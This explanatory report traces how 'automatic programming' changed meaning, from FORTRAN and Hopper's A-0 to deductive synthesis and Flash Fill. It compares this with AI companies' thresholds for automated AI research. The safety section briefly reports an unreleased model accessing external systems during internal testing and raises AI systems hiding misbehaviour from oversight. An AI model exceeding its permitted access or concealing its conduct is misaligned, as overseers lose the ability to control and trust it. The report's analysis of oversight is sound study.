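# The shifting meaning of automatic programming and the thresholds for automated AI research

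## Automatic programming and AI research thresholds: the background

Automatic programming means having a machine do work that is, at the time, part of a programmer's job. Engineers have used the phrase since the 1940s for a series of different inventions, most of which lost the name once they became ordinary. AI companies now attach safety duties to a related idea, the point at which AI systems carry out or greatly speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Both ideas are defined by comparison with what people currently do themselves.

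When IBM released the programming language FORTRAN in 1957, John Backus, who ran the project, presented it as a system for automatic programming. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that FORTRAN was probably producing more than half of the machine instructions at some sixty computer installations. Today nobody would call FORTRAN automatic programming. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, made the same observation, though they thought the phrase "quite appropriate" for the 1950s. The description changed even though FORTRAN still turns formulas into instructions, as it did in 1957.

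### What "automatic" is relative to

A program is a sequence of instructions for a computer. The processor can execute only machine code, which consists of numerical instructions for very small steps, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. A compiler is a program that translates code in a more readable language, such as FORTRAN, into machine code. A specification describes what a program should do, and a person or a machine writes the program from it.

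It is hard to say where a specification ends and a program begins. Rich and Waters give the example of a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a brief, vague requirement, and an accounting expert expands it into a detailed one in the vocabulary of accounting. A systems analyst turns that into a specification in the vocabulary of programming, and a programmer writes FORTRAN code from it. A compiler then takes another step of much the same kind. Someone who wrote machine code by hand in 1950 would have seen the FORTRAN code as a specification.

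Automatic programming usually means the generation of programs by computer from a specification, as Gordon Novak, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, defines it in a page of notes titled *Automatic Programming*. He adds that people once used the term for compilers and for assemblers, which are simpler translators that turn short names for instructions into machine code. "Automatic", he writes, has meant "more automatic than current practice".

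Let *a*(S) be the share of programming work that a system S takes over, and let *p*(t) be the share that machines ordinarily take over at time t. (A single number is a simplification, since different systems automate different things.) On Novak's gloss, S counts as automatic at time t only if *a*(S) > *p*(t). If S is good, programmers adopt it and *p*(t) rises to *a*(S), so S stops counting as automatic even though it hasn't changed. A system can therefore keep satisfying the definition only if people don't adopt it. By contrast, FORTRAN satisfied the definition "translates algebraic formulas into machine code" in 1957 and still does, because that definition doesn't refer to current practice.

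The standard for what counted as automatic programming was very low at first, but had risen a long way by the 1970s. In a 1978 talk, Backus recalled with some amusement that in 1953 a system could qualify by letting programmers enter numbers in decimal. Ershov wrote in *Automatic programming*, a 1970s encyclopedia entry, that the phrase had first meant translating an algorithm into machine code, and later meant constructing the algorithm itself from a compact description of the problem.

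Rich and Waters give another reason why the goal recedes. Even if users can simply write down what they want, somebody has to compose those descriptions carefully, find the mistakes in them and revise them as needs change. Rich and Waters thought these tasks would strongly resemble programming, whatever anyone called them, so automatic programming would not end programming as people had imagined. Their example was the spreadsheet, which lets an accountant get results without hiring a programmer, though keeping a complicated one in order over several years is very like maintaining a program.

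### If a model can do this, then the developer must do that

Thresholds for automated AI research are much newer. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, a developer's policy on which AI capabilities would require which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, so it is a relative term too. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections.

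Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. In his example, X, which he calls the tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot store the model that securely should not keep it at all. Karnofsky thought the arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive, since those who expect a long wait would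 expect to pay for little more than the tests.

An if-then commitment requires someone to decide whether a model has capability X. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give amateurs the model, set them to work on the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had search engines and textbooks but no model. Developers instead use substitutes, sometimes laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins but more often simple tests of knowledge in chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so failure is decent evidence that a model lacks the capability, but success is only weak evidence that it has it. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for a clear demonstration.

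In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which also commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. Later that month, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework in the same weeks that it was applying the existing one.

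The "then" varies a good deal in strength. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's approach as detecting when a model attains a given capability level and having plans ready to mitigate the risk. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, the company still chose the mitigations case by case. Anthropic initially made a firmer promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, but dropped it in February 2026 in a rewrite that Karnofsky led. Williams and Freund report two reasons for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals, and Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures.

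The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table that lists, for each threshold, the company's own plans and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. This weakens its commitment to act when a threshold is reached, but it may make its judgment about the threshold more honest, since a company that expects to spend less on safeguards has less reason to avoid concluding that it has reached one. It is still awkward that the company that pays for the safeguards is also the first to judge whether the thresholds it wrote have been reached.

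The wording now also has some legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with both.

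### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

AI research and development is the work of making better AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide this work into several activities. Researchers think of ideas and choose among them. They design experiments, which includes writing code and assembling data, and run them, often across many machines that they have to monitor for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. AI research automation is the use of AI for any part of this work, from proposing a hypothesis to running the whole sequence. An AI research threshold is the level of automation, or of resulting acceleration, at which a framework requires stronger measures. Six of the twelve companies that METR surveyed included AI research among the threats they covered, alongside others such as biological weapons and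 cyberattacks.

Automated AI research is an unusual item on that list because its danger comes from its effect on all the others. Karnofsky suggested that a company forecast when its models will reach a tripwire and plan its safeguards to be ready by then. Suppose the forecast is two years and the safeguards take eighteen months. If AI doubles the rate of progress, the models reach the tripwire after one year and the safeguards are six months late, unless AI speeds up the work on them too. Anthropic gives essentially this reason in its policy, which says that automated AI research alone could accelerate capabilities until all the other threats in its table develop very quickly.

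Safeguards might not speed up equally. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Retraining displaced workers and writing sensible regulation also take years, and faster experiments may not shorten either.

Automated AI research raises concerns about oversight as well as speed. OpenAI says it tracks what it calls AI self-improvement because it could create new challenges for human control. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge of their own systems that they need to notice errors, while automated researchers produce more code and more decisions for them to check. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to check the work and concentrate decisions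 about dangerous capabilities among them. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the gap might shrink. AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. Automating routine work could free researchers for supervision, and defensive technologies might arrive before the attacks they guard against. A shortage of computing power could also limit the acceleration. They leave the net effect open, and describe the evidence for a self-reinforcing loop, in which AI systems build increasingly better AI systems, as limited but suggestive. A company can want a warning without settling that dispute, because if the loop is real, it should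 prepare before the loop starts.

### Can progress move a threshold?

By November 2026, companies and their evaluators had to apply these definitions to real models. The news agency AP (2026) reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quoted a 10 November filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met its AI research threshold.

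A threshold of this kind needs a baseline to compare the model with, and the choice of baseline matters. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are the simplest example. In the wording that METR collected in 2025, OpenAI used a fixed baseline, measuring a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021. Amazon used a moving baseline, measuring the help against other publicly available research or tools, with no date. Once a strong model is public, it arguably counts as an available tool, and the next model has to add something material on top of it. Read literally, Amazon's wording would allow a series of models to each add a little without any of them qualifying, even if the last could do far more than the policy's first readers had feared.

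The comparison is harder still for AI research because it often involves people's jobs. Some thresholds depend on whether AI could replace a company's researchers. But Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time verifying experiments as AI takes over more of the work. If "researcher" means whoever holds the job today, a model that could do everything a researcher did in 2023 might fall well short of replacing one in 2026, because much of that work would no longer be part of the job. FORTRAN stopped being called automatic programming for the same reason, as the work it automated was no longer considered part of programming. This raises the question of whether progress can change the meaning of a threshold that depends on current practice before anyone judges whether a model has reached it.

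The comparison with automatic programming is this report's own argument and does not come from the literature on frameworks. Chan and colleagues mention programming languages, but as an encouraging precedent for oversight, because higher-level languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

The parallel also has a weakness. No duty lapsed when compilers stopped counting as automatic programming, and nobody stood to gain or lose money from the change. A company facing an expensive safeguard has money at stake, which probably makes a shift in meaning more likely. On the other hand, a framework has an official text, which "automatic programming" never had. The company can use that text to define a word by reference to a date, as OpenAI did with 2021, if it sees the need before practice changes.

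## From paper tape to compilers, 1945 to 1960

Solving a problem on a computer in the late 1940s took several kinds of work. A mathematician or engineer planned the calculation, choosing the equations, the numerical method and the order of the steps. A coder wrote those steps as machine instructions and gave every quantity a numbered location in storage. Somebody typed the instructions on a keyboard that punched them into paper tape, and then the search for mistakes began. Hopper (1978) recalled in *Keynote Address* that she and her colleagues on the Harvard Mark I, a Navy computer of the Second World War, were called "coders" because the word "programmer" had not yet come over from England.

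One person often did more than one of these jobs. John Carr of MIT complained in 1952 that mathematicians did much of the coding when they could have been planning problems and evaluating results. In his paper, he wanted the machine to take over as much of the routine work as possible. *Algebraic*, in the online encyclopedia of programming languages HOPL, reproduces the paper.

When IBM (1954) described its plans for FORTRAN, it estimated how each dollar spent on an average problem was divided. Analysis and programming took less than 25 cents, and coders' time, including their debugging, took more than 25 cents. Computer time for debugging and for running the finished program took about 25 cents each. IBM therefore grouped programming with planning and counted coding separately. By that division, the tools of the 1950s automated coding, although their inventors usually called them automatic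 programming.

### Copying and adding

The first programs for MIT's Whirlwind computer were in hexadecimal (base 16), and people translated them by hand. C. W. Adams and J. T. Gilmore then wrote a conversion program that accepted pairs of letters. A coder typed "ca" and a location *n* to tell the machine to clear the accumulator, the register where it did arithmetic, and add the contents of *n*. The typewriter punched the letters into paper tape, and the conversion program turned each pair into the five binary digits the machine required. Whirlwind's programmers also devised a scheme in which coders gave locations their own names and the conversion program worked out the real addresses. Carr found that this made it remarkably easy to insert a forgotten instruction.

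In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) wrote that many programmers in 1954 meant no more by "automatic programming" than aids that still left the coder to choose every instruction.

Coders also saved effort by reusing one another's work. When Hopper needed to calculate a sine on the Mark I, she asked a colleague for his subroutine, a ready-made piece of code, and copied it out of his notebook. By the time she was working on the UNIVAC I, around 1951, the addresses in such routines all started from zero. If a routine contained a jump to its own line 5, and the coder placed the routine at line 200 of a new program, the jump had to go to line 205. Coders made many mistakes in adding these numbers and in copying the code, where a 4 might turn into an A, or a B into 13. Hopper noticed that the computer was very good at both adding and copying.

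Her answer was A-0, which she wrote between October 1951 and May 1952. The user supplied a series of call words, each naming a subroutine in a library and followed by details of its inputs and results. For each call word, A-0 copied the subroutine from the library, adjusted its addresses, filled in the details and wrote it onto an output tape directly after the previous one. Hopper called the system a compiler because it compiled items from a library, which is not what the word means now.

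Jumps made this harder. The UNIVAC I could store only 1,000 words, so A-0 wrote out the new program as it went along and could not go back to correct it. For a backward jump, A-0 looked up where the earlier operation had started. But if operation 17 needed to jump forward to operation 28, operation 28 had no position yet. Hopper set aside an area at the end of the memory for these jumps and called it the "neutral corner". Operation 17 jumped to a spot in that corner, and A-0 set a flag for operation 28. When A-0 reached operation 28, it found the flag and added a second jump from the corner to the start of operation 28. Hopper took the idea from basketball, where she used to throw the ball to a teammate, run ahead and get it back.

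A-0 took over the copying and adding, but the user still had to break each formula into single operations and put them in order. Its successor, A-2, only made those operations shorter to write. For example, "ADD 00X 00Y 00Z" added *x* to *y* and called the sum *z*, and "MUL 00Z 00T 00W" then multiplied *z* by *t*. Backus described the A-2 of early 1954 as largely a "subroutine-fixer". Hopper argued for such systems on the grounds that the subroutines and the program that assembled them worked, so the only mistakes left for people to make were major ones in logic. She took 200 copies of her paper on A-0 to a conference in Pittsburgh in May 1952 and brought about 100 home.

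Interpreters were more popular than compilers at the time. An interpreter, such as John Mauchly's Short Order Code of 1949, reads one statement, runs the subroutine for it and then moves to the next. It never writes out a machine program, so it has to decode a statement again each time that statement runs.

### Formulas as input

The idea of a machine that writes programs is older than electronic computers. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) quotes a July 1836 note in which Charles Babbage imagined punched cards directing his calculating engine to punch more cards. In 1945 Konrad Zuse designed a notation for describing any computational procedure and wrote 49 pages of chess algorithms in it. His manuscript did not appear in print until 1972, and the designers of FORTRAN knew nothing about it.

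Alick Glennie's Autocode, in use on the Manchester Mark I by September 1952, let programmers use letters for quantities. The line "+b − x → x" subtracted *x* from *b* and put the answer in *x*. This line looks like algebra, but some other Autocode words referred to particular registers of the machine, and Autocode could not handle floating-point numbers, a format for very large or very small values. Whether it was the first algebraic compiler depends on what counts as algebraic. Backus credited J. H. Laning and Neal Zierler of MIT with the first, and said he could not recognise Glennie's sample program as algebraic.

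Laning and Zierler's system was running on Whirlwind by May 1953. Knuth and Trabb Pardo compared early languages by writing the same artificial program in each, built around the function √|*t*| + 5*t*³. Backus displayed the Laning and Zierler version in a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*. In that version, the function takes up one line and is written in nearly ordinary mathematics, except that the square root and the absolute value each appear as F with a catalogue number. The programmer no longer had to split up the formula or decide which part to calculate first.

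The language had no statement for repeating a group of steps, and programs ran about ten times slower than hand-coded ones. The compiler turned each expression into a subroutine and stored it on a magnetic drum, and an interpreter then carried out the floating-point arithmetic. Most of the computing world ignored the system. Backus heard of it only in May 1954, at a Navy symposium on automatic programming, after his own group had begun planning FORTRAN.

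### How FORTRAN translates a formula

A coder could have written the formula R = A + B × (E + F) in seven instructions on the IBM 704, the computer for which Backus's group designed FORTRAN. The table traces these instructions with A = 1, B = 4, E = 2 and F = 3. T is a spare memory location, and the 704 had a second register that held one of the numbers in a multiplication.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Accumulator |
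|---|---|---|
| CLA E | Clears the accumulator and adds E | 2 |
| FAD F | Adds F | 5 |
| STO T | Copies the accumulator to T | 5 |
| LDQ T | Copies T to the second register | 5 |
| FMP B | Multiplies the second register by B | 20 |
| FAD A | Adds A | 21 |
| STO R | Copies the accumulator to R | 21 |

The third and fourth instructions have no counterpart in the formula. The coder needed them because the 704 left a sum in one register and took a multiplier from the other. Coders had to keep hundreds of such facts in mind.

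In FORTRAN the programmer types R = A + B*(E + F). Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, explain the translation with a slightly longer formula that also contains a power. The compiler scans the formula once from left to right. Multiplication comes before addition, so the compiler in effect inserts parentheses until the order is explicit, and at every left parenthesis it begins a new line with a new name for the value inside. Some of these lines merely rename a single letter, and it deletes them. Three lines remain:

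u₀ = A + u₁
u₁ = B × u₂
u₂ = E + F

The lines give a correct order for the calculation when read from the bottom up. Translating each line separately into instructions that fetch a value, operate on it and store the result would take nine instructions, including one to store u₁ and another to fetch it again immediately. But the multiplication has just left u₁ in the accumulator, where the next addition will use it, so the compiler omits both of those instructions and produces the same seven as the coder.

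It found similar savings in longer formulas. Backus and colleagues' first example is a root of a quadratic equation:

ROOT = (−(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 − A*C))/A

Here SQRTF means square root and ** means "to the power of". The compiled program calculates B/2.0 only once, although the formula contains it twice. It squares the result by multiplying it by itself, which is quicker than calling the general routine for powers. If the programmer had written the exponent as 2.0 instead of 2, the program would have called the slower routine.

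### Whether a machine could match a good coder

People told Hopper that a computer could not write a program because it could only do arithmetic and lacked human imagination and dexterity. She replied that the dexterity was in the program a person had written for it, and that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America*, compared many programmers of the 1950s to a priesthood guarding skills they thought too complex for ordinary mortals.

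But they had better reasons than pride. The automatic systems they had tried slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. Some inventors had advertised their systems as having almost human powers of understanding, but buyers found them clumsy and full of exceptions. When Backus and two colleagues toured IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, most of their listeners didn't believe that FORTRAN would produce efficient programs.

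The 704 made the inefficiency of automatic programming systems a more serious problem. Earlier computers had no built-in floating-point arithmetic and spent most of their time in subroutines for it, which hid inefficiency elsewhere. Suppose a hand-coded program spends 90 seconds on this arithmetic and 10 seconds on everything else, and a program produced by an automatic system takes three times as long on the rest. The total rises from 100 seconds to 120, which a user might tolerate. The 704 did the arithmetic about ten times faster, which cuts it to 9 seconds in this example, so the hand-coded program takes 19 seconds and the automatic one 39. Backus feared that customers might well reject FORTRAN if its first programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones.

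His group therefore spent most of its effort on efficiency, particularly in loops that work through tables of numbers. Calculating a table entry's address from its row and column involves a multiplication, which a good coder avoids by adding a fixed amount to the previous address. If each column has 20 entries, moving one place along a row means adding 20. To do the same, the compiler had to analyse the whole program and find where the row and column numbers changed in regular steps. It also had to allocate the 704's three index registers, which held these running addresses. One part of the compiler wrote the program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. Another simulated a run, using random numbers to choose between branches, to estimate which stretches the machine would execute most often. A third then fitted the program to the three real registers and moved the extra loading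 and storing to the stretches that seldom ran.

The first compiled programs, produced in 1956, often astonished the people who had written the compiler. It had rearranged some calculations so thoroughly that the group suspected a mistake and had to study the code before accepting that it was right. Backus thought they would not have made such changes themselves. The episode partly answers the objection about imagination, but it also supports Hopper's reply, since whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain what it had done.

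Backus reported in 1958 that users had found FORTRAN programs about as fast and about as long as hand-coded ones, but he gave no table of timings and was describing his own product. Customers' heavy use of FORTRAN shows that they found it worthwhile, but not that it matched hand coding for speed, because a somewhat slower program could still have saved money on coders' wages. Asked in 1978 why sceptical users had adopted FORTRAN so quickly, Backus put it down mainly to economics (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*). The evidence does rule out the belief that automatic systems must always be several times slower than hand coding.

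### The forecast and the results

IBM had predicted in November 1954 that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It inferred from the prices quoted earlier that solving a problem would then cost less than half as much, since only the analysis and the final run would remain. It also expected each machine's output to almost double, because debugging took up half the available time.

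In an encouraging early trial, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote a job in four hours as 47 FORTRAN statements, which the 704 turned into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The output was wrong, but he traced the error to one of his statements, corrected it and got the right answer. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues admitted that one job chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure of it.

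The best figures in Backus's 1958 report come from the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming business that kept careful cost records. A debugged instruction there cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with symbolic machine code. The company compared FORTRAN jobs with different jobs written in machine code, so part of the gap may reflect which jobs it chose for FORTRAN. Users elsewhere had often cut elapsed programming time to a tenth.

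These results fall somewhat short of the forecast. If programming and debugging make up a share *s* of the total cost, and FORTRAN reduces that part to a quarter, the new total is 1 − *s* + *s*/4 of the old one. Backus put *s* between a half and three-quarters, which makes the new total between 63 and 44 per cent of the old. The cost more than halves only when *s* is above two-thirds. That is a very large saving for a single tool, but far from eliminating the work. The group was also too optimistic about its own programming. It told customers in late 1954 that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and kept giving the same estimate until it released FORTRAN in April 1957.

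The forecast failed most clearly on debugging. The 1954 plan made no special provision for locating errors in formulas, and Backus later called the planners "hopelessly optimistic". The compiler did catch syntax errors. When Westinghouse received an unlabelled box of cards that month and guessed that it was FORTRAN, the first test program produced a message identifying a statement that lacked a comma. At General Motors, a session of compiling and running took 10 or 15 minutes, and correcting and recompiling a program of more than 300 to 400 statements was usually too expensive to be worthwhile.

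No compiler of this kind could detect that a valid formula was not the one the programmer intended. In the quadratic formula above, changing the plus sign before SQRTF to a minus gives the equation's other root, so a programmer who typed the wrong sign would get an efficient program for the wrong root. The programmer also still had to choose which equation to solve and which method to use. Backus and colleagues had aimed only to let a programmer specify a numerical procedure concisely and get an efficient program from it. They thought that devising a general plan was often a small job compared with coding it.

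### When compilers lost the name

The names were unsettled from the start. The Navy's 1954 symposium was about "automatic programming", while IBM (1956) called its manual *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*. The manual's title was more exact, since IBM had counted coding and programming separately two years earlier. But "programmer" was replacing "coder", a change Backus compared to calling janitors custodians, because the new word suggested a higher class of work. Once coders were called programmers, a machine that did their coding could count as an automatic programmer.

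Backus still used "automatic programming" for FORTRAN in the title of his November 1958 report. By 1961 FORTRAN was available on seven IBM computers, and IBM's *General Information Manual FORTRAN* of that year introduced it as a "formula translating system" that removed most of the difficulties of machine language. This wording is only weak evidence of a change, since it had been part of FORTRAN's full name from the beginning. The change is clear by August 1976, when Knuth and Trabb Pardo surveyed A-2, Autocode, Laning and Zierler's system and FORTRAN together as early "high level" programming languages. In 1978 Backus put "automatic programming" in quotation marks and warned that a programmer of that time would find it difficult to grasp what the phrase had meant in 1954. Compilers therefore stopped being called automatic programming at some point between late 1958 and the mid-1970s, but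 these sources don't give a more precise date.

The meaning of "programming" had begun to change earlier. Backus and colleagues wrote in 1957 that the man in the 47-statement trial had "programmed" the job in four hours, referring to his writing it in FORTRAN. IBM's *FORTRAN Programmer's Primer*, which first appeared that winter, promised to relieve the programmer of "clerical" work by leaving the mechanics of coding and optimisation to the 704. Only three years earlier, by Backus's account, programmers had rightly regarded that work as a complex and creative art.

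After FORTRAN, a programmer was someone who wrote out the steps of a calculation in a language like it and then found the mistakes.

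## Program synthesis from logic and examples, 1969 to 2020

A FORTRAN programmer still had to choose the steps of a calculation. By the end of the 1960s, some researchers were using "automatic programming" to mean something more ambitious, in which a person would state the desired result and the machine would find the steps. This is program synthesis, which produces a program from a logical specification, examples or a description.

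Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, specified a program for the whole-number square root of *n* roughly like this:

sqrt(*n*) = find *z* such that *z* is an integer and *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)²

If *n* is 10, the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. Anyone can check a proposed answer against this line, but it gives no method for finding one.

### Reading a program off a proof

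*Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) explains the deductive approach, which turns the specification into a theorem. Suppose the program should accept any input *a* that meets a condition P(*a*) and return an output *z* that satisfies R(*a*, *z*). The theorem is that for every *a*, if P(*a*) holds, there is some *z* for which R(*a*, *z*) holds. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find *z*, and that method becomes the program.

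Manna and Waldinger write the proof as a table with an extra output column, which keeps track of the program but does not affect the proof. For example, the specification for a program that finds the maximum of two numbers *a* and *b* requires an output *z* that is at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them.

| Step | Still to prove | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the specification | *z* ≥ *a*, *z* ≥ *b*, and either *z* = *a* or *z* = *b* | *z* |
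| Try *z* = *a* | *a* ≥ *b* | *a* |
| Try *z* = *b* | *b* ≥ *a* | *b* |
| Combine the two cases | nothing | if *a* ≥ *b* then *a*, otherwise *b* |

Substituting *a* for *z* makes most of the specification trivially true and leaves only *a* ≥ *b*. So *a* is a correct answer whenever *a* ≥ *b*, and by the same reasoning *b* is a correct answer whenever *b* ≥ *a*. At least one of these conditions holds for any two numbers, which completes the proof, and the last output is the program. The rule for when to return *a* and when to return *b* comes from the proof's division into two cases and isn't stated in the specification.

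Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, described an early system that derived LISP programs from proofs. They reported that its programs were free from logical errors and did not need debugging. IBM had hoped for nearly the same from FORTRAN, but proofs gave a real reason to expect it, since a program derived from a valid proof must meet its specification. The specification can still be wrong. For example, a user who wants the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* might require only that the result be at least as large as both, forgetting that it must also equal one of them. A program that returns |*a*| + |*b*| would then be provably correct.

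Cordell Green's QA3, another system from 1969, could use one relation for several tasks. Let R(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is a sorted version of the list *x*. To check an answer, a user asked whether R held between two particular lists. To sort a particular list *x*, the user asked whether some *y* satisfied R(*x*, *y*). To test an existing program *g*, the user asked whether R(*x*, *g*(*x*)) held for every *x*. To get a new sorting program, the user asked whether, for every *x*, some *y* satisfied R(*x*, *y*).

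QA3 wrote a program that put two numbers in order. Sorting a list of any length was much harder, even though Green did part of the work himself. He made merging one item into a sorted list a separate task, and he included in his question the assumption that the program already worked on all but the first item. QA3 still could not write the program in a reasonable time until he rewrote the axioms, the facts it reasoned from.

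A program for lists of any length has to repeat some step, and a proof that covers every length needs mathematical induction, which shows that if the program works for one length, it also works for the next. Manna and Waldinger wrote that the 1969 systems had trouble expressing induction, which made it hard for them to form programs with loops. In the proposal *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, researchers at SRI, the institute where Waldinger worked, blamed the "disappointing performance" of earlier work partly on weak theorem provers and partly on the unnatural language in which people had to state the problems.

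By 1978 newer theorem provers could handle induction, but they could no longer prove that some *z* exists, which is the kind of theorem that synthesis needs. Manna and Waldinger designed their method to do both. They had not implemented it when they described it in 1978, and they published it in a journal in 1980. They did have a different system running, DEDALUS, which rewrote a specification repeatedly until it became a program. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) emphasised that the specifications given to DEDALUS contained no hint of the algorithm.

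### Programs from examples

Most people who need a small program can't write a specification in logic. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied online forums where Microsoft Excel users asked experts for help, and found that they usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. The exchanges that followed could go on for days. One user wanted to extract phone numbers from longer entries. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, and failed on an entry that had no bracket. The second took the characters around the first hyphen, and failed on an entry with a hyphenated name. The third extracted groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and the user was satisfied.

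Gulwani built a system to replace the expert, and Microsoft included it in Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. The user types one or more results next to the original entries, and Excel fills in the rest. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call Flash Fill a first mass-market product of this kind of programming.

The system searches only programs in a small special-purpose language. These programs can copy part of an entry, insert fixed text, join pieces, repeat a step and choose between cases. Patterns such as "the start of the second number" determine where a copied piece begins and ends. Gulwani left out some common features of pattern languages, such as a choice between alternatives inside one pattern, because they would have made the search much slower.

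Suppose a user types 425-706-7709 as the result for (425)-706-7709. There are 2,048 ways to cut those twelve characters into consecutive pieces, and many ways to produce each piece. A program could copy 706 as the second number in the entry, copy whatever stands between the two hyphens, or insert 706 as fixed text. Listing every combination quickly becomes impossible as entries get longer. But the result contains only 78 possible pieces (12 × 13 ÷ 2), and the way to produce one piece doesn't depend on how the program produces the others. The system therefore works out each piece once and stores the solutions in a network, in which every path from start to finish is a complete program. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) reports that in a later version, which could also look things up in tables, the network typically represented about 10²⁰ expressions.

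When the user gives another example, the system keeps only the programs that fit both examples. If no single program fits all the examples, the system sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart. In one list of phone numbers, some entries lacked an area code, and the user wanted to add 425 to those. The resulting program added the code to any entry that contained fewer than three separate numbers.

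The system still has to pick one program from those that remain. It ranks programs higher if they have fewer pieces, copy text rather than insert fixed text, and use broad patterns rather than narrow ones, on the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right. This ranking can select the wrong program. To turn (425)-706-7709 into 425-706-7709, a two-piece program copies 425 and then -706-7709. The program the user wants has five pieces, because it copies the three numbers and inserts two hyphens. The two-piece program ranks higher but fails on 510.220.5586, which has no hyphens to copy. Once the user types the correct result for that entry, the system discards the two-piece program. To help users find such cases, the system highlights any cell for which the remaining programs give different results.

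Gulwani tested the system on more than 100 tasks from help forums and Excel's product team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average, needed at most four rounds of interaction per task, and found a correct program whenever its language could express one. He had designed the language after studying such forums, so the results show that it handled common spreadsheet problems but are weaker evidence of how far the method would extend. For instance, it could not turn a date into a day of the week, because the text of a date does not include the weekday. The 2012 version partly overcame this limitation with tables of background facts, such as month names, and could turn 6-3-2008 into "Jun 3rd, 2008".

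A program can also fit every example for the wrong reason. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to count visits to the pages in a "pictures" folder of a website. His examples showed the number of visits if the address contained "pictures" and zero otherwise. The system had no pattern for that word, yet its results were right. Gulwani looked at the program and found that it counted slashes, which worked because all the picture pages, and no others, had six slashes in their addresses.

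Zorn got the right total, so for his purpose it made no difference. Gulwani aimed only for the remaining programs to agree on the entries in the user's spreadsheet, however much they differed elsewhere. That limited aim is a large part of why the method succeeded in spreadsheets, where users have the data in front of them and can often see when a result is wrong, and where many programs are used only once. If Zorn had kept the program and the site had later added /um/people/sumitg/pubs/2012/paper.pdf, which has six slashes, the program would have counted a research paper as a picture.

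### What a complete system would need

Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California had already included an exchange between user and machine in his definition of automatic programming. *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) describes an automatic compiler as only one component of the system. The system also needed ways to acquire the specification, determine that it was the intended one, and interactively translate it into a lower-level specification that the compiler could handle. PROW began with a finished specification, so it left the first two jobs to its user. Flash Fill does a little of everything on Balzer's list, since it collects examples, highlights doubtful cells and searches for a program.

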